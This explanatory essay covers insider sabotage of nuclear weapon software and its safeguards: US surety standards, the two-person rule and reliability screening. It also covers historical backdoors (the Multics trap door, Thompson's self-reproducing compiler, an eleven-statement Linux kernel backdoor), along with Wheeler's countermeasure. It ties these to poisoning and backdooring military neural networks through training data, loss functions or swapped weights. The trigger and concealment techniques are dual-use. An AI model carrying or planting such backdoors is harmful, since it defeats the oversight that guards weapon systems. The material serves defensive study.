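# Insider sabotage of nuclear weapon software, and which safeguards carry over to training military AI models

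## Planted code and nuclear-critical software: the basic terms

Insider sabotage of nuclear weapon software occurs when someone whose job gives them access to the code deliberately adds an unauthorized function. The function might send a launch command that no commander ordered, or block the command that makes a weapon safe. Such a *planted function* may run all the time, or it may be a *backdoor*, which stays idle until a hidden condition, its *trigger*, switches it on. The trigger could be a date or a particular number in a message. Armed forces face a related problem with neural networks, programs that get their behavior from training on data, because the people who prepare the data or run the training can plant behavior too.

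Ordinary testing is a weak defense against all of this, because a test can show that a system does what it should but not that it does nothing else. Analytic Design Laboratories, a small company that won a US research award to build tools for checking nuclear software, gave the example of a missile. Engineers can easily enter the right authorization codes and confirm that the missile launches. For a nuclear weapon, they must also confirm a *negative requirement*, that there is no way to launch the missile without the codes. The company added that engineers conventionally call such requirements untestable. It was selling tools for the job and had reason to stress the difficulty, but simple arithmetic supports its claim.

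Suppose a saboteur adds a condition that skips the code check whenever an incoming message contains one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers (about 1.8 × 10^19), so a tester who sends a million of them at random has roughly one chance in 18 trillion of hitting the trigger. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. The tester also doesn't know that the trigger is in the message, since it could depend on the clock or on the order of earlier messages. A clean test result is therefore very little evidence that no planted function exists.

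Examiners can also read the program's code, which must contain the condition. The US Air Force requires Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), an independent examination for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes, for its most sensitive software. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires the examiners to verify that the system performs authorized functions when it receives authorization, "and nothing else."

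### The four surety standards

The negative requirement descends from a short list at the top of US policy. *Surety* is the Pentagon's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) contains four surety standards. In plain words, they commit the department to measures that prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon in an accident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned;
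2. deliberate prearming, arming, launch or release of a weapon without proper orders;
3. inadvertent prearming, arming, launch or release, both in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones such as a fire;
4. unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means," that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized prearming, arming, launch or release.

The Department of Defense defines "prevent" here as minimizing the possibility of an event, and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. No one could honestly promise absolute assurance that a negative requirement will be met.

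A malicious developer most directly threatens the standards on deliberate unauthorized use and unauthorized actions, since code is a digital means of acting on a weapon. The developer can also undermine the standard on inadvertent use by quietly removing a safety check, so that a later fault or operator error may cause what the check would have prevented. Protection against a nuclear explosion in an accident depends more on the warhead's physical design than on software.

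The four standards do not cover one kind of sabotage, a planted function that keeps a weapon from working when the president orders its use. But the department's definition of surety does, because it includes preventing any "degradation of weapon effectiveness."

The reference to digital means is recent. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The previous fourth standard called only for "adequate security" of the weapons. The new wording takes effect only after the department and the armed services revise their own manuals, which has been slow. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, published by the department under its new name, the Department of War, still listed the 2014 edition of the main implementing manual, last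 amended in May 2021. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive issued that January, implements both the 2024 standards and the 2014 manual. More than 80 specialists met for three days in 2025 to rewrite the Air Force's software manual, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*; the 2020 edition, amended in 2022, has the old wording. The delay matters less than it might seem for sabotage by a developer, because the standard on deliberate unauthorized use already applies to any route, including software.

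### Critical Signals

The standards are too general for an engineer to check a program against. The Department of the Air Force makes them concrete by following signals. A *critical function*, in its terms, is one that readies a nuclear weapon for use. A *Critical Signal* is an action or message that intentionally helps to activate such a function, or helps to disable one for the sake of safety. The Air Force distinguishes seven types:

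- **Authorize:** entry of a code that directly permits use of the warhead, for example through a permissive action link, the coded lock on many nuclear bombs.
- **Prearm:** the first consent at the start of a nuclear mission, which the crew can still reverse.
- **Launch:** activation of the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon.
- **Release:** separation of a weapon from an aircraft.
- **Arm:** readying the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system.
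- **Navigation Validation:** confirming the location of the target before the fuze can work, and protecting the targeting data.
- **Safing Command:** a message that puts the weapon into a state in which the final, irreversible step cannot cause a nuclear detonation.

The first six come from what the Air Force calls human intent, the act of an authorized person. The Air Force treats human intent as implicit for the Safing Command. The system should send that command when operators withdraw their consent, when it detects a failure that could affect Critical Signals, or when circumstances change so that a detonation would no longer be what the humans intended. Software can therefore go wrong by creating or passing on a signal that nobody authorized, or by failing to create or pass on a Safing Command. A saboteur could try to cause either failure, and a missing Safing Command may go unnoticed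 until someone needs it.

The office in charge of a weapon program must trace every Critical Signal from the human act to the function on the weapon. It must list each component along the path, the effect that component could have on the signal, and whatever protects the signal. A component has an impact if it can, by design, interpret the signal's meaning. It also has an impact if it can change the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or keeps the system from returning to a safe state, unless the receiver can check that the signal is genuine and intact. Software that has such an impact, or that can stop a Safing Command, is *nuclear-critical software*.

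The manual's example is a component that converts a prearm signal from one digital form to another. If the signal is encrypted and the converter cannot read it, the converter cannot meaningfully alter it and has no safety impact. The same converter is nuclear-critical if the signal is not encrypted and the weapon cannot check where it came from.

Examiners concentrate on the code this tracing identifies, so a saboteur who knows the results has a reason to work just outside that code. A program outside the signal path could still corrupt one inside it if the two share memory. The Air Force recommends that separate components not share memory space, and its criteria also cover software that merely connects to nuclear-critical software. Its definition of software includes scripts, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does. An insider may be able to sabotage a system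 by changing a parameter rather than program code.

### Accidents, outside attacks and insiders

The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) names accidents, unauthorized acts and "adversarial subversion attempts" as distinct dangers, which call for different defenses.

Engineers can estimate the probability of accidents. In its companion manual on the design of nuclear weapon systems, the Department of the Air Force (2023) limits the chance that faults will accidentally ignite a missile's motors to less than one in 10 million over the system's lifetime in normal conditions. For an inadvertent programmed launch, the limit is one in a trillion per missile. Figures that small usually come from multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards, but this method doesn't work against a saboteur, who can disable two safeguards in one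 edit. The manual also has a rule that doesn't rely on probability. It requires that, before authorized nuclear actions begin, no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts can lead to the authorization, prearming, arming, launch or release of a weapon. This rule is closer to what is needed against sabotage, though a single planted function might have the same effect as several unauthorized acts.

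An insider already has the access that an outside attacker must first gain, for example by breaking into a network or tampering with a supplier's product. The two may also work together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear facilities, and its 2020 publication *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* uses "collusion" for cooperation between an insider and an outsider or between two insiders. Collusion between insiders is a problem for any safeguard that relies on one colleague watching another.

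Insiders in a software project also differ by position. A developer can write the planted function, an examiner can deliberately overlook it, and someone who maintains the tools or delivers the finished files can alter the product after honest colleagues have approved it. The Department of the Air Force accounts for the possibility of a corrupted examination by requiring NSCCA teams to protect their own work against sabotage.

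Insiders are hard to stop partly because they have authorized access. The IAEA observed in the 2008 edition of its guide that insiders can combine their access rights with their authority and knowledge of a facility to get around its protections, and that they have more opportunity to pick the most vulnerable target. The guide is about nuclear facilities, but the reasoning applies well to code. A developer who edits a launch-control program arouses no suspicion, because editing it is part of the job. Developers also tend to know how others will test their work, and those who do can choose a trigger that no planned test will set off. This is one reason the Air Force bars NSCCA teams from sharing their methods and plans with the developers.

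A planted flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, and programmers make those constantly. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write code in the language C that looks innocent and readable, passes visual inspection by other programmers, and secretly does something malicious. In 2015 the organizers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that aims to reduce nuclear dangers, to set a problem from nuclear arms control verification. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* lists "plausible deniability of the intended error" among the criteria for choosing the winner. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, counted more than 40 entries and called them all high in quality. The contest shows that ordinary programmers can write such code on request and make the flaw look accidental, but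 it did not measure how often trained examiners would catch it. An investigator who finds such a flaw may be able to repair it without ever establishing that anyone meant harm.

### Source code, compiled code and compilers

Programmers write *source code*, text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A processor cannot run that text directly, so a program called the *compiler* translates it into *compiled code*, a file of binary numbers that stand for elementary steps such as copying a value, comparing two values or jumping to another instruction. Translation usually strips out the programmer's comments and many of the names, which makes compiled code slow and difficult for people to inspect. An insider can plant a function in the source, alter the compiled file, or corrupt the compiler so that it inserts behavior that appears nowhere in the source. In the compiled file,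 changing one instruction can turn "stop if the code is wrong" into "carry on regardless." The Department of the Air Force wants its examiners to read the source, compile it again themselves and compare the result bit for bit with what the developer delivered. A mismatch can reveal that somebody changed the delivered file. A corrupt compiler is harder to catch this way because the Air Force expects developers and examiners to use the same compiler, although the examiners must acquire their copy independently.

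### How a neural network gets its behavior

A neural network has source code as well, but the code mostly describes arithmetic: take some input numbers, multiply them by other numbers, add up the results and pass them on through a series of layers. The multipliers are the *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody writes them by hand. They typically start out random. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the *loss*, L), and calculates how the loss would change if each weight w moved slightly. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

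w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the network handles its training examples well and, if training goes well, new ones too. The data thus determine much of the network's behavior, as source code does in a conventional program, and anyone who changes the data changes the weights. The Air Force asks that all source code be intelligible and easy to audit, but a file of weights has no line that a reader could recognize as a launch condition.

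Several people are usually involved in turning raw data into a model in service. Data curators collect, filter and label the examples. Engineers write the training code, which sets the structure of the network, the loss and the order of the examples. Operators run the training, sometimes for weeks on thousands of processors, and save copies of the weights along the way. Evaluators test the result, and a manager or official approves its release. In a small team, one person may do more than one of these jobs.

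A curator could plant behavior through *data poisoning*, adding or altering training examples so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. An engineer could tamper with the loss function, and an operator could add a short extra round of training or swap the weights file for another. The official who approves the release will often have little evidence besides the evaluators' scores, which cover only the inputs that someone thought to try.

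## From 1961: the two-person rule and the screening of people

The US Air Force had to plan for skilled insiders in 1961, about a year before it expected to put its first Minuteman missile on alert. Minuteman was an intercontinental missile kept in an unattended underground silo, where it received commands by buried cable. Five launch control centers, each with a crew of two officers, shared control of a squadron of 50 missiles. Launch commands from two centers were enough to fire all 50. If only one center survived an attack, its crew could still fire them after a six-hour delay.

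In July 1961 the secretary of the Air Force asked a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive who later ran NASA, to review the Minuteman missile's safety and its flexibility in war. Its findings appeared that September as the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). The committee compared a Minuteman squadron to one large computer. It noted that nuclear safety rules had traditionally governed people's conduct, but that in Minuteman a machine had replaced many of the people.

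### What the Fletcher Committee feared

The committee found that a single person could get at the decoders in a silo during maintenance. These devices checked incoming launch codes, so anyone who examined them could learn the codes. With enough time, that person could generate two launch commands and fire the entire squadron. The committee proposed sending several guards with every maintenance crew, so that such a plot would take at least three people. It also wanted decoders that erased their codes as soon as anyone opened them.

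Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and missiles, already required two people for almost any operation. The committee doubted that two were enough for Minuteman, because 50 missiles could be launched at once. It also distrusted the usual method of multiplying the chances that each of two people will misbehave, which is correct only if they act independently. The committee pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers came in spurts. It recommended a simple wall between the two launch officers to make it harder for one to coerce the other.

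The right code could also turn up by chance. Each silo had a mechanical decoder that accepted one 18-bit code out of 262,144 and could test perhaps ten sequences a second. The committee's engineers estimated that a random electrical signal would probably trigger a launch in about 15 hours. The committee recommended a one-minute wait after each wrong code, which would raise the average to about six months. But a well-prepared person with good test equipment could try to infer the code from electrical activity in the device instead of guessing. The committee wanted engineers at Western Electric, who were already analyzing the system's safety, to attempt this with the circuit diagram. It also called for permanent "devil's advocate" teams.

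Its main recommendation was a *launch enable system*, which would keep each missile disabled until an officer deliberately enabled it over a separate circuit. Until then, a switch in the silo would interrupt the wiring that ignited the first stage and opened the silo, so a false launch command on the main network could not fire the missile. The committee had considered posting officers beside every silo, but the Air Force estimated that this would double the missile's operating cost over five years. As a compromise, the enable switches would be in the same room as the launch officers. If someone cut the cable, the missile would become enabled, because the designers did not want a single explosion to disable ten missiles.

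The index to the committee's files lists messages from November and December 1961 about the "Fletcher changes" to Minuteman, so the Air Force took up at least some of the proposals. The launch enable system seems to have been among those it took up. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which covers a later version of the missile system, includes faults in launch-enable equipment. The Air Force did not make three people the general minimum, and its rule still requires at least two.

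### Unauthorized launch analysis

Boeing was calculating the probability of an accidental launch with fault trees, a method that Bell Telephone Laboratories had introduced in a 1962 study of Minuteman's launch controls. An analyst puts the unwanted event at the top of a diagram and works down through the faults that could cause it, alone or in combination. Boeing's ground rules left out sabotage because they assumed that failures occur at random and that crews connect and operate the system properly.

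The Pentagon came to examine deliberate acts separately. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) defines an unauthorized launch as the deliberate launch or release of a nuclear missile or bomb before an emergency war order, excluding bombs that a crew jettisons. In an *unauthorized launch analysis*, specialists look for human actions that could defeat a weapon system's safeguards. They start once they have enough design data, cover everything from the missile to its support equipment, and update the analysis when the system changes. A safety group uses the results to judge whether the system meets the surety standard on deliberate unauthorized use and to recommend changes to the design or operating procedures.

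The Fletcher Committee's maintenance worker illustrates the reasoning. The analyst begins with the access the job provides, in this case to the inside of the silo. The worker could learn the launch codes there and use them to send two valid commands. The analyst also has to ask how many other people would need to help or deliberately ignore what the worker was doing. Guards raise that number, and a decoder that erases its codes prevents the worker from getting them. The department lets analysts give a qualitative answer, which is sensible because nobody has good figures for how often trusted technicians betray that trust.

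The method should also work for a programmer, who has access to the source code, although the 1996 text does not mention sabotage during development. Because a finished analysis would be very useful to a saboteur, the department restricts it to people who strictly need to know.

### The two-person rule

The Air Force calls its version the two-person concept. Under the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020), an instruction that the service amended in 2022, a team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorized. Each of them must:

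- hold certification under the personnel reliability program;
- know the nuclear surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
- have completed nuclear surety training;
- have an assignment to perform the task.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) defines a *no-lone zone* as a place where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task. A violation occurs when someone alone in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. A person may step into a lavatory out of the others' sight if nothing critical is within reach. A specialist who doesn't qualify may enter to do a particular job, but only when escorted by a qualified pair who can recognize a wrong act. A guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone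 inside.

The second person must take immediate steps to stop a wrong act, so they must be able to recognize one. A cook could watch a technician connect a cable to the wrong terminal and honestly report seeing nothing unusual. The rule therefore requires two people with overlapping skills, which makes it expensive wherever the work is specialized.

The Air Force now states a more modest aim for the two-person rule. In 2013 the aim was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect or unauthorized act. In the Air Force's 2020 instruction, the aim is to minimize and detect opportunities for such an act.

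The same instruction keeps some experts away from weapons because of what they know. It bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from a two-person team that could reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's label for information about how someone could deliberately detonate a weapon without authorization. The instruction also bars people with a certain assignment code. For an explanation of the code, the Air Force refers readers to another of its instructions, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) lists as *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies*. The code probably marks people who have worked on or read studies of unauthorized launch.

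### A second person at the keyboard

The rule does protect some software. The Air Force designates certain items as *critical components*, and the National Security Agency may request this status for software and hardware that it produces for nuclear weapon systems. Two-person protection of a critical component may last from its production to its destruction. A storage room can have two locks, with no one person able to open both. These measures make it hard for one person to tamper with a finished product, but they are not evidence that its authors wrote it honestly.

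The two-person rule is harder to apply to writing the software. A second person's presence provides much of the protection in a missile silo but very little here, because a colleague can sit at the programmer's desk, see every keystroke and still miss the flaw. The flawed line may be harmless except in combination with another file, or may pass for an honest mistake, as in the Underhanded C Contest.

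How much a second person reduces the risk depends on their skill at spotting flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that one programmer in 10,000 would plant a well-disguised flaw. If the sabotage needed two willing people who decided independently, a random pair would be willing one time in 100 million. But the sabotage also succeeds if an honest colleague overlooks the flaw. If that happens half the time, the chance that the pair delivers a planted flaw is about one in 20,000, so the second person only halves the risk.

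A wrong turn of a switch in a silo may take effect immediately, but a wrong line of code does nothing until someone installs it, so reviewers can spend weeks on it, use tools and call in other people. For code, "promptly" could reasonably mean before the program reaches a weapon. This works only if nobody can change the code after the review, so a two-person rule for programming depends on strict version control.

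### The two reliability programs

The Defense Department screens the people on these teams. Its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in May 2022) holds the commander solely accountable for judging whether someone is fit for duty. Each service formally designates the posts that need certification and must keep their number to a minimum. Candidates undergo a personnel security investigation and must agree to let officials review their medical, mental health, police and employment records, as well as their credit reports.

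Screening continues after certification. A *certifying official* must observe members often, and members must report anything about themselves or each other that could affect reliability. The program also includes drug testing. For someone who hasn't been observed for a while, such as a reservist with a civilian job, the official can add interviews, record checks or a call to the employer.

An official who has doubts about a member can suspend them from nuclear duties without starting formal removal. Medical treatment, medication or a short period of stress may be reason enough, and none of these implies misconduct. Formal removal, called *decertification*, follows when the certifying official determines that the person no longer meets the standards and a reviewing official agrees. The person can return if the cause no longer exists. The Army and Navy let people submit a written rebuttal,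 and the Navy also lets them appeal the reviewing official's decision, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). In the Air Force, a person can only ask a higher authority to reconsider.

Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program* reports that more than 12,000 Air Force personnel were in the program in 2012, and that running it took nearly 38,000 hours of work at bases. That is about three hours per person per year. The services also send the Pentagon annual status reports, and an office there looks for bad trends in decertification. Removal figures would show how active the program is better than how well it works, because they leave out people it should have removed but did not.

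The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants design and build the warheads, has its own Human Reliability Program, under Part 712 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, for people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to large quantities of weapon-usable material. They need a Q clearance, the department's clearance for its most sensitive nuclear information. Certification also requires a medical assessment with a psychological evaluation, and reviews by supervisors, managers and security officials. The department repeats the assessment and reviews every year, and it tests people at random for drugs and alcohol at least once every 12 months. A supervisor who has a concern about someone's reliability must take that person off the sensitive duties while managers investigate.

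### Whether programmers and verifiers are covered

Both programs apply to particular posts rather than whole professions. The Department of Defense's policy statement refers to "specified duties" with nuclear weapons, command and control systems, and related material and equipment. It requires enrollment for people in sensitive positions within nuclear-capable units. It does not mention programmers or the people who verify their code, many of whom work for contractors far from any such unit. The program covers contractor employees when their contract requires it. Programmers also need certification if they join a two-person team, but that requirement does not apply to those who never enter a no-lone zone. Energy Department managers can propose adding posts whose holders could do unacceptable damage, and a warhead programmer's post might qualify.

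These general rules do not settle whether a particular programmer or verifier is in a reliability program or holds only a security clearance. A clearance mainly concerns whether a person can be trusted with secrets, while the reliability programs add medical review and a supervisor who is supposed to notice changes in the person from week to week. Whether a reliability program covered an engineer who trained a model for a nuclear system would likewise depend on the post and the contract.

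### What screening misses

*NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) reviewed research on insiders for a workshop on nuclear command, control and communications. It included Herbert Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then housed about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Just over a fifth of the base's 5,000 service members had reliability certification. Abrams described four cases in a single year in which certified members committed violence: a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders. None involved an attack on a weapon, so they are weak evidence about sabotage. They do indicate that the certification program could miss people in severe trouble, the kind of problem it should be best at finding.

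According to Schouten's account of work by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, insiders carried out all the cases of nuclear material theft, either alone or with outsiders. Bunn and Sagan attributed many of the known cases of sabotage to disgruntled workers, who presumably wanted to send management a message rather than spread radioactivity. Such grievances often develop after hiring. Schouten also cites research suggesting that insiders more often turn after joining than join with bad intentions, and concludes that initial screening alone has limited long-term value.

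Continuing evaluation is supposed to catch people who turn after their initial screening. A 2005 study of 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure found that managers or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior in 97% of them. The study began with known saboteurs, so it doesn't show how often honest employees cause similar worry. Suppose that a workforce of 10,000 contains one saboteur, and that 5% of the honest employees also behave in ways that worry someone. Colleagues would then notice about 500 people, of whom at most one is the saboteur. Many colleagues would also not report what they noticed. In a survey at a large energy organization, employees were less likely to step in when the person was senior, when they doubted that a report would stay confidential, or when they didn't know how to make one. They also doubted their own ability to interpret what they saw. The lead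 programmer on a weapon project may be senior and also behave in ways that colleagues find hard to interpret.

Motives also change. A Defense Department research center found that 74% of the American spies in its sample from the 1980s acted for money alone, but only 7% of those from 1990 to 2007 did. Divided loyalties motivated 57% of the later group. A credit check is much more likely to reveal debts than a change of allegiance.

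Defenders of screening can reply that nobody intends it to work alone. The Department of Defense calls its program "a critical link" in nuclear surety, which implies there are others. Screening also strengthens the two-person rule, because a saboteur who needs an accomplice has fewer willing people to choose from. Some of its benefit is hard to see, because the plots it deters leave no record. Researchers whom Schouten cites observed that the difficulty of recruiting insiders at nuclear facilities seems to have deterred terrorists.

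This reply is persuasive but incomplete, because the Fletcher Committee's point about independence also applies here. Layers multiply each other's strength only if they fail for different reasons, and a patient, careful person may be good both at passing interviews and at hiding a flaw in code. For software, the case for screening is strongest when another layer examines the code without relying on anyone's opinion of its author.

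### The programs in 2026

The American programs appear to have entered 2026 without a major redesign. The Defense Department still uses its 2015 manual, as amended in 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds the service's own requirements to that manual. This edition added the Space Force and requires all certified military personnel to take a drug test every calendar year. The Department of the Air Force rewrote it partly to help certifying officials make decisions more efficiently, after years of complaints about paperwork.

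The program is now one of two branches of the Air Force's wider program for personnel reliability assurance. According to Air Education and Training Command, the other branch is the Arming and Use of Force program, which certifies people to carry weapons on duty. Schouten noted in 2019 that not all other nuclear powers follow the American model.

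## 1974 to 2024: demonstrations and cases of code planted by insiders

The two-person rule and the reliability programs depend on judging people. In the early 1970s, researchers working for the US Air Force planted sabotage in the software itself to see whether anyone would notice.

### Multics

Multics was an operating system for large shared computers. MIT and the computer maker Honeywell were developing it, and the Air Force wanted to run it in the Pentagon for users with different security clearances. Honeywell at first turned down a proposal to strengthen its security because it considered Multics secure enough already. A team under Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, then set out to prove otherwise by attacking it. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprinted the team's 1974 report and added details that the original had left out.

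The Air Force team broke in easily. Tom Van Vleck, who had written the Multics password code, recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper during a meeting. An intruder who relies on an existing flaw loses access once someone fixes it, so the team used its access to plant a backdoor, which it called a trap door.

The team chose a small routine that ran with the system's highest privileges. Other programs called it with three values, the last of which was an error code. They added instructions that compared the 72 bits stored just after that code with a secret key. If the bits matched, the routine copied a word of memory from one address to another, both given by the caller, which was enough to read or change anything in the system. Otherwise it returned as usual. With 2^72 possible keys, ordinary testing would almost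 never have triggered the copying. Saboteurs of neural networks later used the same design, with a rare trigger and otherwise normal behavior.

The team altered the compiled code but not the source, so programmers could not see the change in a listing. They patched both stored copies of the routine and reset the files' "last modified" dates, because the staff regularly checked those dates for tampering. The next ordinary build of the system then installed the backdoor. The team had first chosen a different routine, but learned that the developers were about to revise and recompile it, which would have erased the patch.

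The job took about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. Karger and Schell judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics experience could have done it. They had to impersonate a system staff member to reach the files, a step a real one could have skipped.

In the spring of 1973 the team briefed Honeywell, which recompiled the routine to keep the backdoor from reaching other sites. The team also planted a second change in the software for Honeywell's new 6180 computer, which was harmless but could have been made malicious by altering one instruction. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error code during a security audit at General Motors. Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180. Karger and Schell are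 the better witnesses because they planted the change and confirmed its arrival, though Van Vleck may not have counted a harmless change as a back door.

The 1974 report also identified a military system that could be sabotaged in the same way, the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Programmers without security clearances were writing its software at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, on a computer that many other people could use. Karger and Schell did not claim that anyone had sabotaged the system.

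### Myers on subversion

Philip Myers, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, generalized from these experiments in his 1980 master's thesis, *Subversion: The Neglected Aspect of Computer Security*. He distinguished subversion from accidental disclosure and from penetration, in which an attacker exploits an existing flaw. A subverter creates the flaw, and can choose one that is likely to survive new versions of the software. They may introduce it during design, coding, distribution, installation or maintenance.

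Anderson (2002), a later student at the same school, summarized and extended this work in *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat*. The paper credits Myers with the idea that someone who understands how a system is developed can steer a whole team into building a weakness without its members realizing it. This is a problem for the two-person rule, because a diligent partner could write half of the flaw and never see the other half. Anderson adds that the person who plants a backdoor is usually not the one who later uses it.

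### A compiler that reproduces its own backdoor

The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code of Multics. The Air Force could then recompile everything, which would remove a backdoor that existed only in compiled code. In 1974, Karger and Schell described a way around this. The Multics compiler was written in PL/I, the language it translated, so its developers used it to compile itself. A saboteur could alter the compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled certain parts of the operating system, and to insert the same alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Karger and Schell did not build this, but they estimated it would cost perhaps five times as much as their other backdoors.

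Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, did build it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document," which turned out to be the Multics report. He worked in three steps:

1. He added a test to the source code of the C compiler. Whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it would insert code that accepted a password Thompson knew, as well as the user's real one.
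2. He added a second test for the source code of the compiler itself. Whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself, it would insert both tests.
3. He compiled this altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and restored the original source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the compiler from its clean source got another corrupt compiler, and anyone who compiled the login program got one with a backdoor, though no source file contained any of the malicious code.

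A compiler can contain something its source does not, even when nobody has sabotaged it. Thompson gave the example of adding a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character with the numerical code 11, to a C compiler. The programmer first has to write the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the number with the new symbol, because the compiler can now translate it. The number then exists only in compiled code, and each version of the compiler copies it into the next.

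The attack also defeats a bit-for-bit comparison if the examiner compiles the login program with the same corrupt compiler, because both files then contain the backdoor and match.

Thompson seems to have tried the attack on his colleagues. According to thaliaarchi's notes *Trusting Trust*, a second-hand source, someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor. Thompson concluded in his lecture that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe, and he suggested that trusting the programmers might matter more. If there were no other defense, nuclear programs would have to rely on screening their programmers.

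### Wheeler's second compiler

David Wheeler, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, thought that the real trouble was the lack of an independent check. He supplied one in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), which extended a paper he had published in 2005. In the simplest case, the examiner has a suspect compiler A and its source code s, and A was originally made by compiling s with an earlier copy of itself. The examiner chooses a second, unrelated compiler T that can also translate s, and then does the following:

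1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, X = T(s).
2. Compile s again, this time with X. The result is Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will not match A, because T and A translate programs differently. But if A has no backdoor, X and A are translations of the same source and should behave the same way. Both should produce the same file when they compile s, so Y should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it has instructions that appear nowhere in s. T does not put them into X, so they are missing from Y, and Y does not match A.

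The method works only if the compiler under test produces the same output every time it receives the same input, so the examiner may have to deal with things like time stamps in the output. T can contain malicious code, as long as none of it affects this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt A and T in matching ways, which is hard because the examiner can choose T years after the attack or even write it specially. The Air Force's practice of buying compilers without revealing their use works differently, by making it harder for a seller to know which copy to corrupt.

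Wheeler gave a formal proof and applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in wide use, and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler. On his web page about the method, Wheeler stresses that passing the test shows only that the compiled file matches its source, not that the compiler is harmless. A backdoor written openly in the source would pass. Someone still has to read the source, but after a compiler passes, what they find there also holds for the compiled file.

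The same approach is much harder to apply to the processor that runs the software, because there is no easy way to check that two chips are identical. Wheeler points to A2, a sabotaged processor that researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated in 2016. A single employee at a chip factory could have planted the change.

### Eleven statements in Linux

In a 2002 demonstration at the Naval Postgraduate School, Emory Anderson, a Navy officer, added eleven C statements to the Linux kernel in two unrelated places. The kernel is the central part of the operating system and has millions of lines of code. The demonstration did not require a compiler trick.

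The first was the code that handles damaged network messages. Every message of the kind he used carries a *checksum*, a number that lets the receiver detect errors in transmission, and the kernel discards any message whose checksum is wrong. Anderson made the kernel first compare the wrong checksum with two values he had chosen. If it matched either, the backdoor switched on and read a user's identification number from another field of the message. The second place was the function that decides whether a user may open a file. With the backdoor on, this function approved every request from that user and handled everyone else's requests normally.

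In the demonstration, a file server first denies the attacker access to another user's files. The attacker sends one message and can then read, change or replace any file on the server, including files that even the administrator's account cannot access. A second message switches the backdoor off, and the server denies access again. Nobody at the server has to open an attachment or run a program.

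Anderson planted the code openly and made no real attempt to hide it. His work is therefore good evidence of how little code a saboteur needs and how much that code can do, but not of how well it escapes notice. His trigger was also crude, because the checksum has only 16 bits and about one randomly damaged message in 33,000 would have set it off. He pointed out that a saboteur could make the trigger as long as necessary.

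Other students at the school built similar demonstrations within months, as Anderson, Irvine and Schell report in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*. They argue that reading source code will miss a well-made backdoor in a large system, partly because programmers tend to leave code alone if they don't understand it and it causes no trouble. They also think background checks are not enough. They propose concentrating all of a system's protection in a core small enough for examiners to verify completely. The Air Force's tracing of Critical Signals has a similar purpose.

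Schell contributed to the Multics study, Anderson's thesis and this paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be. Programmers with no connection to him provided better evidence on whether a flaw can go unnoticed by people reading the code.

### The Underhanded C Contest

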